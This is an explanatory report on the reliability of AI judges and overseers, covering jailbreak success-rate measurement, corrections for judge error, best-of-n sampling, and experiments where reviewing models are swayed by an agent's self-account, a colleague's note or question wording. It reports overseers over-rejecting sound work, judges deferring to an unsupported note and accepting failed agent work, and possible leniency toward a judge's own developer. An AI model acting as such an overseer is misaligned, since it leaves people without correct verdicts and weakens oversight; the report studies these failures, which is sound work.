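Estimating h and f requires human labels, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the first judge's corrected rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, however many other responses the judge scores. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating f, so Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels unevenly. With 165 harmless and 35 harmful responses, the margin falls to about 6 points.

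Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more successes on the first and counts more false ones on the second. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real difference of this kind when one judge graded biology answers, with a J of .09 on one model's answers and .38 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can even make the worse model look better.

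A reported rate also limits how large f can be, because the rate cannot fall below f as long as the judge flags harmful responses at least as often as safe ones. Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tended to score safe responses as unsafe, but their benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%, so f cannot have been higher than that. If f were 10% and the judge missed no harmful responses, the true rate would still be only about half the reported one, at just under 10%.

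### Judges compared on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses, about 45% of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of three human annotators. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, trained for the task, and the other three were small chat models with a short grading prompt. The reported rates, f, d' and c below follow from Gao's figures. A negative c means the judge leans towards finding harm.

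| Judge | h | f | Reported success rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 1.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.9 | +2.0 |

Phi and the larger Qwen model have almost the same sensitivity, but the success rate measured with one is more than four times the rate measured with the other. Gao prompted all three chat models to act as a "strict AI content-safety classifier". "Strict" could mean flagging readily or demanding firm proof, and the prompt did not specify which. Gao did not tune this wording and notes that it may explain some of the missed successes.

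Multiplying by precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%. It doesn't help with the larger Qwen model, whose rate stays at about 8%. The full formula could correct both, but much less reliably for Qwen. Using Gao's 596 labels to correct a large new batch with the same share of harmful responses would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the classifier and 13 for Qwen.

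The judging procedure can matter as much as the model. Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) compared six published procedures, running five of them on the same judge model. People had found 73 real successes among 330 responses that contained no outright refusals. The table gives results calculated from Mu's figures for three of those five procedures.

| Procedure | h | f | Reported success rate | d' | c |
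|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 23% | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 89% | 5.8% | 24% | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 26% | 1.9 | +0.3 |

JailbreakBench's procedure gives a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT's first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES breaks the request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. All three use nearly the same criterion, so the more structured procedures' better results came from distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones more accurately. JADES also came first on a second set of 400 responses, but its developers built that set, so its lead on the first set is stronger evidence.

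All three reported rates are close to the true 22%, although JailbreakBench's procedure missed a quarter of the real successes, because it also counted some failed attacks as successes. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested found 48 successes among 1,040 responses, the same number as human judgments gave, but 16 of its 48 were wrong. A judge can therefore report the right rate without being reliable on individual responses, and its errors may stop cancelling out when the true rate changes.

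All eight judges in that study scored 918 of the 1,040 responses as failures and 10 as successes. The 112 they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 real successes, so moving a cut-off could greatly change the measured success rate. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when a score of at least 3 counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. For a judge with a ten-point scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off tested, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. These comparisons depend on the labels of one annotator, who might have set a different threshold for success.

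### How precision correction reordered attacks

Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a first AI judge had scored as successful attacks. The responses came from five attack methods and four target models. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful, although the paper gives this share as 78%.

The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. A different cut-off would not have helped much. On one target model, a judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, which corresponds to a d' of about −0.1 to 0.5.

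These responses were harder to judge correctly than ordinary red-team transcripts, because one judge had already rated every one a successful attack. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one group of these responses and 58% of another, compared with 90% of Gao's. The 90% may overstate its accuracy, since HarmBench's developers had assembled Gao's responses to validate that classifier.

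In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place when the rates were multiplied by the first judge's precision. False successes can therefore change which attack ranks first, but the corrected order may also be wrong. People labelled only the responses that the first judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many real successes it missed. If it missed more for some attacks than for others, the corrected ranking would place those attacks too low.

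### Should a judge of harm be conservative?

An older argument is that researchers should choose the judge with the fewest false successes, because any success it reports is then probably real. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six judges on 100 prompts and responses, and reports how often each judge counted a failed attack as a success or missed a successful one, measured against the majority vote of three experts.

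Gao's results show how badly this rule can fail. It would select the smaller Qwen model, which had the lowest f but reported a success rate of 3% when people had found 45%. That model also had lower precision than the larger Qwen model (89% compared with 94%), because precision depends on how many real successes a judge finds as well as how many false ones it reports.

The rule can also produce the wrong ranking of two models. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier had the fewest false successes, 6 among 992 failed attacks. But it missed 5 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 and 16 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly responses to requests for misinformation. It therefore reported success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, whereas the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. On Mu's data, the rule would correctly select JADES, which had the fewest false successes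 and the fewest missed ones. The rule is safe only when the candidates detect similar shares of the real successes.

Whether a judge is conservative depends on the claim its scores are used to support. Someone who claims that a new attack works should worry most about failed attacks scored as successes, while a developer who claims that a model is safe should worry most about successful attacks scored as failures. The burden of proof belongs on the person making the claim, so the judge should score unclear attacks as failures in the first case and as successes in the second.

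*X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, shows how far apart those defaults can be, even with recent judges. It had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 score the same scenarios. The first column of figures counts a scenario as harmful only if both judges score it as harmful, and the last counts it if either does.

| Target model | Both judges | GPT-5.6 | Opus 5 | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
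| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 23.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 39.6% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 19.6% | 16.4% | 28.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.6% is the cautious figure when claiming that the attack works, and 50.0% when claiming that the model is safe. Opus 5 found more harm than GPT-5.6 in every target except the Claude model. This would be consistent with a judge being lenient towards its own developer's models, but four targets without human labels aren't enough evidence to establish that.

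*MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored several attacks, counting a success only if three judges agreed. Reported success rates fell most for attacks whose original judges had been permissive. However, Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

A very low reported attack success rate is weak evidence of safety if the judge misses most real successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge detects 20% of real failures and never flags a false one, finding no failures in 300 transcripts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. Human labels are needed to tell which limit applies.

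### When one flagged response is enough

Many studies generate several responses to each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. This magnifies f in the same way as rejecting a proof when any of several checks reports an error. If the model never produces harmful output and the judge's errors are independent, a judge with an f of 0.03 has a 95% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 responses. One method that Schwinn and colleagues tested can try up to 10,000 responses per request. At that number, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would report a false success for 63% of requests.

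More responses also give the model more chances to produce something harmful, so part of the increase may be real. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without disguising them. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to a keyword check for refusals, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a model using StrongREJECT's criteria. An informal check by hand found real successes for about 42% of requests. Repetition therefore did produce real successes, but more than half of those counted by the keyword check were false.

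Success rates based on different numbers of responses are not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a rival, using a single response. In their own experiment, they sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request and got a success rate of 83% on a model for which the best of 17 attacks in another study had scored 88%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is only approximate. A fairer test would sample as many responses to the unmodified requests as to the attack and score both with the same judge.

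Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, and a request with five has a 71% chance. The 71% figure is probably lower in practice, because a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may wrongly flag similar ones. People can also read the flagged responses. With 50 requests, 100 responses to each and an f of 0.03, they would have to read about 150 false successes, plus any real ones, instead of all 5,000.

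## Auditors and fact-checkers whose default was never stated

A red-team judge has to score ambiguous responses one way or the other even if its prompt has no rule for them. Other reviewers also have to make such calls without a rule, and their default may depend on text that nobody meant as an instruction, such as an account of how the work was done, a colleague's remark or the wording of a question. Several experiments from 2026 changed only this surrounding text, not the work under review.

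### Longer accounts of the checking

AI agents often submit an answer with an account of how they reached and checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a detailed account made some reviewers more suspicious. The paper was testing whether such accounts make reviewers careless, because the checking appears to be done already.

Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. An assistant recommends one of four restaurants, and a second model, the overseer, reads seven review excerpts and accepts or rejects the recommendation. Half of the recommendations met every requirement and half broke exactly one. Chen and colleagues told the overseer that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that it should verify claims against the evidence. They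 did not tell it what to do about a claim that it could neither confirm nor refute.

Each recommendation came with no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, or the detailed version plus a statement that the assistant had rechecked one requirement. In faulty recommendations, that statement was false, because it concerned the requirement that the restaurant did not meet. Chen and colleagues also varied whether each review excerpt named the restaurant it described. Five models each judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

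The table shows how often each overseer rejected a correct recommendation, first with no account and then with the fullest one.

| Overseer | False rejection, reviews unnamed | False rejection, reviews named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear trend |

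The overseers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whichever account they saw, even one with the false statement about rechecking, and 98% of their correct rejections named the requirement that the restaurant broke. With unnamed reviews, the criterion (c) for all five models together moved from −0.9 to −1.6, further towards rejection, while d' rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The rise in d' means little because the overseers caught every error when they saw the fullest account, so its size depends on the usual correction for rates of 100%.

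The errors were also easy to catch. The overseer could always see the evidence against a faulty recommendation, so detection had almost no room to improve and extra suspicion could do little except cause false rejections. For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, adding a detailed account prevented about 7 false acceptances and caused about 105 false rejections. It would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance were at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection. Chen and colleagues did not test hidden errors. A detailed account might help to conceal those, or it might make an overseer suspicious enough to find more of them.

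The overseers' stated reasons show that they placed the burden of proof on the recommendation. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the overseers said in about 60% of false rejections that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This objection was fair, since a complaint about an $80 meal could have been about any of the four. But it was only a reason for doubt, not evidence against the recommendation, and the overseers rejected the recommendation because of that doubt.

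Naming the restaurants eliminated that complaint. With the fullest account, naming them lowered false rejection by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. The overseers still caught nearly all the errors, so they were judging better as well as rejecting less. About half of the explanations for the remaining false rejections cited supposed evidence against the restaurant. Most of the others cited the lack of any review positively confirming one of the requirements. By one count, Qwen gave that reason 3 times when it saw no account and 15 times when it saw the fullest one.

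Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the claims of verification rather than to length, partly because false rejection stopped rising between the detailed account and the next, longer one. Qwen's rate was 98% with the detailed account and 96% with the longer one. This is suggestive, but an effect of length could also level off, especially so close to 100%.

Filtering out low-confidence verdicts would not have fixed Qwen's errors, because its average stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9). Gemma's confidence did fall, from 91 to 76. The two Claude models were the steadiest, but they share a developer, and five models are too few to show what makes an overseer resistant.

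### A colleague's verdict in the prompt

Reviewers often see what an earlier reviewer thought. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects judges that can investigate for themselves. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. They could read the record of the agent's work, run code, query databases and inspect files. The tasks came from five datasets with automatic checks that established the right answer.

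Each judge first assessed about 980 tasks without a hint. Brown and colleagues then repeated every assessment with a note added to the system prompt. In the note, a supposed domain expert had concluded "with confidence" either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict and never gave a reason. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

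| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts reversed | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76% → 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 71% → 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 75% → 75% |

All four judges reversed their first verdict more often when it had been wrong, so their own findings still had some influence. But Opus went from being the most accurate judge without the note to the least accurate with it. Sonnet looks much more resistant, partly because it reversed only 3% of its correct verdicts on one large dataset, SWE-Bench Verified, where it was judging work by its own model. On the other four datasets, it reversed 20%.

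A note alleging failure turns correct verdicts into false rejections, and a note alleging success turns them into false acceptances. The note alleging failure did more damage on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Sound work rejected after a note of failure | Failed work accepted after a note of success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres (databases) | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
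| AJ-Bench Deep Search (web research) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 21% | 36% |

One possible explanation is that one claim is easier to refute than the other. A judge can disprove "everything is complete" by finding a single gap, but it has to check every requirement to disprove "something is missing." Brown and colleagues did not test this. They suspect the reversal on SWE-Bench occurred because models had seen the benchmark in training, or because the agents' own passing tests made a note of success more believable.

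The wording of the note made a large difference. In another experiment, Sonnet examined failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. Brown and colleagues then showed it a note and measured the share of previously unmarked types that it now marked. When the note said that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 65% of them. When the note said that an expert had flagged the errors and that they should be verified, Sonnet marked 22%. Rewriting the two notes as commands changed these figures to 46% and 24%.

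Notes that were more authoritative or confident also had more effect. Sonnet marked 80% of the remaining errors when the note came from a domain expert and 38% when it came from another AI judge. When the note came from an automated checker, Sonnet marked 62% of errors described as "definitely" present and 22% of those described as "possibly" present. All of these runs had really failed, so some of the added errors may have been real. The percentages therefore show how much each note influenced the judge, which may differ from how much it misled the judge.

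Moving an identical note changed its effect by about half. Sonnet marked 77% of the remaining errors when the note was in the system prompt, 66% when it was in a user message at the end, and 43% when it appeared as a turn by the agent under review. When the note was repeated 25 times among the agent's turns, Sonnet marked 42%. Models apparently give text in the system prompt more authority, so an operator who pastes a colleague's comment there may unintentionally strengthen it.

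The judges reversed 8% of their correct verdicts even when the note came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete, compared with 26% when it came from the confident expert.

In their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges usually investigated properly and then overruled their own findings. In one case, a judge queried a database, confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, and still failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment". A panel of AI models classified two thirds of Sonnet's harmful reversals and three quarters of Opus's as this kind of error. The open-weight judges more often invented a fault or stopped investigating too soon.

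Telling a judge to investigate more is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The Claude judges gave way more often in longer investigations, though this may be because harder cases took longer. A one-line warning against relying on earlier reviews worked better, cutting Sonnet's harmful reversals by about 70%. But it also cut the helpful ones by 60%, so much of its effect was to make Sonnet ignore correct and incorrect notes alike.

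In Chen's experiment, an assistant's assurances about its own work provoked suspicion, while in this one an expert's assurance led judges to accept failed work. The different results may be due to who gave the assurance, but the tasks and models also differed, and neither experiment varied the source in a way that would isolate its effect.

### Asking whether work is good or bad

A question can bias the verdict even if it contains no opinion. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models a question and its negation about the same item, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The questions covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response gave real help with a prohibited request.

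Every model contradicted itself on some items. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5-mini did so 5.7% of the time, GPT-5 5.8% and Llama 3.3 70B 7.9%. The figure for Llama 3.2 1B was 66%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each question. A model can exceed 50% only by tending to answer both questions with the same word. Size did not guarantee consistency on every task. Qwen2.5-14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items but 71% of the toxicity items.

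Some of the smaller figures may reflect ordinary variation between runs, because not every model lets the experimenter set the temperature to 0. But even a few per cent can matter. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of the responses to prohibited requests. If all those contradictions ran in the same direction, changing only the wording of the question would shift the measured attack success rate by 10.7 percentage points.

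Hwang and colleagues also measured whether each model leaned towards "yes" or "no" relative to the average of all 14. The Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the OpenAI models towards "no", but by less than 3 points. Only Qwen2.5-3B leaned strongly, by 18 points towards "no". Like the bias Dong and colleagues found, this lean is towards a word rather than towards rejecting work, so an operator who changes the question from "Is this answer truthful?" to "Is this answer untruthful?" may reverse the reviewer's default without noticing.

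### Judges that approve nearly everything

Some reviewers lean as far towards acceptance as Chen's Qwen model leaned towards rejection. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. People labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found that about 7.5% was wrong or referred to code that did not exist. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

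Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. These rates give it a d' of 1.1 and a criterion of +0.4. A judge that approved 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would also have a d' of 1.1, but a criterion of +1.2. Gemini was therefore less inclined to approve feedback than a typical judge, but probably no better at telling good feedback from bad.

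On accuracy, the typical judge would score about 91% and Gemini about 81%, both below the 92.5% for approving everything unread.

Combining the judges helped only modestly. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, they caught 31% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. The judges evidently missed many of the same faults, as happens when a proof is checked repeatedly.

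The invalid feedback was harder to recognise than Chen's planted errors because a judge had to work out what the student's program did and what the student had intended. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed to the contrast between lenient and suspicious judges.

### Ruling for one side when the evidence is mixed

A reviewer can apply a burden of proof only if it recognises that the evidence has not settled the matter. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that an AI adjudicator may decide the case on whatever evidence it has, without noticing that the evidence is inconclusive.

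*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a test of four AI systems on Colorado unemployment insurance cases, some of which lacked facts needed for a decision. The systems decided 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but withheld judgement in only 8% to 30% of the incomplete ones. The instruction in the prompt to give a "clear determination" in one paragraph may have contributed to this. A more structured method was right in 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases, so withholding judgement when facts were missing did not require giving up accuracy on the complete ones.

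Unlike *Learning When Not to Decide*, where the difficulty was missing facts, *Cherry-pick Override* tested judges that had all the evidence, but the evidence conflicted. The judges could label a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or short of evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models ruled the claim refuted with an average confidence of 96%, but the dataset's label was "conflicting".

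The main prompt strongly encouraged the right label. It defined "conflicting" in detail, told judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. The first two columns of figures compare how often four newer judges still ruled for one side on 150 conflicting claims under this prompt and under a plain one that only named the four labels and briefly explained each. The third column shows the same rate when the judge used the detailed prompt but first listed the evidence for and against. The last column shows how often that step changed false "conflicting" verdicts on claims whose evidence favoured one side.

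| Judge | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt, evidence listed first | False "conflicting", before → after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 18% → 13% |

With the plain prompt, all four judges ruled for one side on about six claims in ten, so just offering an undecided verdict did little to make them use it. The detailed prompt helped considerably, but it is unclear whether it improved their judgement. The paper contradicts itself on whether the detailed prompt produced more or fewer false "conflicting" verdicts than the plain one. If it produced more, part of the gain came from judges using that label more readily.

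Listing the evidence first clearly helped gpt-oss-120b, which ruled for one side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without giving any more false "conflicting" verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer one-sided rulings but gave 11 more false "conflicting" verdicts, so it mostly became more likely to call any claim conflicting. The change in Mistral's one-sided rulings could have been due to chance.

The judges often ruled for one side just after writing down evidence for the other. When they gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim, their own lists contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, these two judges saw the claims they had decided wrongly under the detailed prompt and had only to say whether the evidence pointed both ways. About two thirds of the time, they said it did and quoted evidence for each side. Failing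 to see the conflict therefore explains only a minority of their one-sided rulings, although the test does not show whether they had considered the conflict when they gave the original verdict.

Majority voting can also suppress an undecided verdict. The older panel of three models ruled for one side on 27 conflicting claims, and in 13 of those cases the third model's verdict favoured neither side. Treating a single "conflicting" vote as decisive raised the panel's accuracy on conflicting claims from 77% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

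All these error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which can be debatable, as in the face-mask example. When two people independently relabelled 20 of the claims, one left three as conflicting and the other left two, with none in common. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable decisions that a qualification was too minor to matter.

### Simulated jurors and the standard of proof

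Criminal trials explicitly presume innocence, but a model may learn from its training data to presume guilt, even though nobody told it to. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that systems trained to predict verdicts lean towards "guilty" because they learn from accounts of the facts that prosecutors wrote to justify a conviction.

General-purpose chatbots do not always lean that way. In a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all acquitted a teenager because the evidence of shared criminal intent fell short. In the real case, a judge convicted the defendant and an appeal court upheld the conviction. One case cannot show whether the chatbots applied a higher standard of proof or assessed the evidence differently.

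In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used 20 models to simulate jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and told them to return "not guilty" if the evidence did not support a charge. Adding an emotional statement by the defendant left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, verdicts became harsher on average, by at most 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale. A defendant's plea could apparently backfire, like the assistant's account of its own checking. The cases had no correct verdicts to compare against, so the harsher ones may or may not have been worse.

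No published experiment appears to have given a model the same case under two standards of proof, as happened to the family court judge in *Winship*. *PROSE* (2026) comes closest. It presents a criminal case with all the facts, with only enough facts to support the charge, without the decisive facts, or with only the accusation. Comparing the verdicts can show whether missing proof changes a model's decision. But the standard stays the same throughout, so the comparison can't show whether a model requires stronger evidence under "beyond a reasonable doubt" than under "more likely than not".

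## Choosing a default and checking that the reviewer follows it

Which default an operator should use depends on how harmful each type of error is, how common flaws are, and how much each error rate changes when the default changes. The table gives the error rates before and after one change in each of seven cases. The last column divides the difference in false rejection by the difference in false acceptance. If half the items are flawed, the stricter setting is better only when one false acceptance does more harm than that many false rejections.

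| Reviewer | What changed | False acceptance | False rejection | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models on research proposals (Ho and colleagues) | Instruction | 74% → 20% | 8% → 64% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o on papers (Lu and colleagues) | Score cut-off replaces own verdict | 4% → 31% | 76% → 39% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini on proofs (Huang and colleagues) | Voting rule | 32% → 16% | 8% → 14% | 0.4 |
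| Trained proof grader (Kong and colleagues) | Training reward | 48% → 28% | 24% → 34% | 0.5 |
| Three judges of code or puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | Debate protocol adds a critic | Down 7 to 10 points | About the same | About 0 |
| GPT-4.1 on chip code (Mahmud) | Reasoning comes before the verdict | 2% → 9% | 59% → 19% | 5.6 |
| Five overseers on recommendations (Chen and colleagues) | Presentation: a detailed account of checking | 1.4% → 0% | 39% → 60% | 15 |

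At other base rates, the break-even ratio is the figure in the table multiplied by the number of sound items per flawed one. If a tenth of proposals are flawed, the strict instruction in the first row is better only when a false acceptance is more than about nine times as bad as a false rejection.

Each row compares error rates on the same items, but the rows can't be reliably compared with each other. Ho and colleagues kept only proposals that human reviewers had found clearly good or clearly bad, while Chen and colleagues always showed the overseer the evidence against a faulty recommendation. The table therefore can't show whether instructions affect verdicts more than presentation does. The votes, the critic and the training also helped the reviewer judge the items, so those rows reflect changes in both its judgement and its default. Some of the false rejections in the voting row are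 actually labelling errors.

The papers' terms are also easy to confuse, since Ho and colleagues' "false positive" is a false acceptance and Chen and colleagues' "false alarm" is a false rejection. The table omits red-team judges because the studies with human labels compared different judges or procedures, not the same judge under two defaults.

### Pricing the errors and estimating the base rate

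An operator can choose a default in five steps:

1. Price the two errors relative to each other.
2. Estimate the base rate from a random sample of incoming work.
3. Measure both error rates on items with carefully checked labels.
4. Choose the operating point with the lowest expected cost.
5. Repeat the measurements after any change of model, prompt or input format.

Suppose a false acceptance costs 20 units and a false rejection costs 1. The expected cost of a batch is then

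20 × flawed items × (1 − H) + sound items × F

The table applies this to 1,000 items and two settings of a reviewer.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work rejected (H) | 65% | 95% |
| Sound work rejected (F) | 25% | 60% |
| False acceptances if 5% are flawed | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| False rejections if 5% are flawed | 237.5 | 570 |
| **Cost if 5% are flawed** | **587.5** | **620** |
| False acceptances if 10% are flawed | 35 | 5 |
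| False rejections if 10% are flawed | 225 | 540 |
| **Cost if 10% are flawed** | **925** | **640** |

The strict setting is the better choice only when more than about 5.5% of items are flawed. At 5% it is worse, even though it has higher sensitivity (a d' of 1.4 against 1.1), because there are so many sound items for it to reject.

A small sample may not show whether the base rate is above or below the switching point of 5.5%. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen items are flawed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Choosing the wrong setting does little harm near the switching point. The loss is 32.5 units at a base rate of 5% and 285 at 10%, so a larger sample is most useful when the plausible range extends well beyond the switching point.

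The reviewer's own rejection rate is a poor substitute for a random sample when estimating the base rate. The lenient setting would reject 27% of items at a base rate of 5% and 29% at a base rate of 10%. The formula that corrects attack success rates could in principle recover the base rate from these figures, but an error of two points in F would be enough to confuse 5% with 10%.

### Measuring both errors

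H and F don't depend on the mix of items, so the test set can be half flawed even if incoming work is mostly sound. This saves a lot of labelling. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample would need about 1,000 items to include 50 flawed ones. But the flaws in the test set should resemble those in real work, since reviewers often catch planted errors more easily.

The items should also come from the pipeline's own work. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on their test did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. The difficulty of the work can also change, even if the subject stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6%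 of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

Wrong labels distort the results most for good reviewers. If 5% of the items labelled sound are really flawed, a reviewer that rejects 95% of flawed items and 3% of sound ones will have a measured false rejection rate of 7.6%, more than twice the real figure. For the strict setting above, the same bad labels would raise the measured rate only from 60% to 62%. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in the coding benchmark HumanEval are wrong, so label errors of this size are realistic. Auditors should recheck accepted items as well as rejected ones, because checking only the rejections can remove false rejections from the count but can't reveal new false acceptances.

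### Thresholds, probabilities and a second look

If the reviewer gives scores, the operator can run it once, calculate the harm from errors at every cut-off, and choose the cut-off with the least. This worked for the paper reviewers that Lu and colleagues tested, whose verdicts had been extremely one-sided.

A reviewer's stated confidence may not work as a score. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 66 when it wrongly rejected one. MiniMax's confidence was only 6.6 points lower when it was wrong, and Qwen's hardly changed. Sending low-confidence rejections to a person would therefore catch some of Opus's false rejections but hardly any of Qwen's.

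Calibrated probabilities are more useful than arbitrary scores because they can be compared directly with a threshold set by the relative harm of the two possible errors. A reviewer is calibrated if, among the items it gives a 5% chance of being flawed, about 5% are. If accepting a flawed item is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the reviewer should reject any item with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being flawed. Calibration near such a low threshold needs a separate check, because a reviewer can be well calibrated on average and still confuse a 2% risk with a 6% one.

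If the base rate rises from 5% to 10%, the odds that each item is flawed roughly double, as long as the flaws are of the same kind. An item with a 3% chance of being flawed now has a 6% chance and crosses the threshold. Calculating this adjustment is safer than putting the new base rate in the prompt, because most of the post-trained models Laubrock tested overreacted to a stated base rate.

Some newer models, called "decision models", give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of them. One, Jev, gave calibrated probabilities on two sets of yes-or-no criteria. The language models it was compared with cost 16 to 325 times as much to run and were significantly more accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

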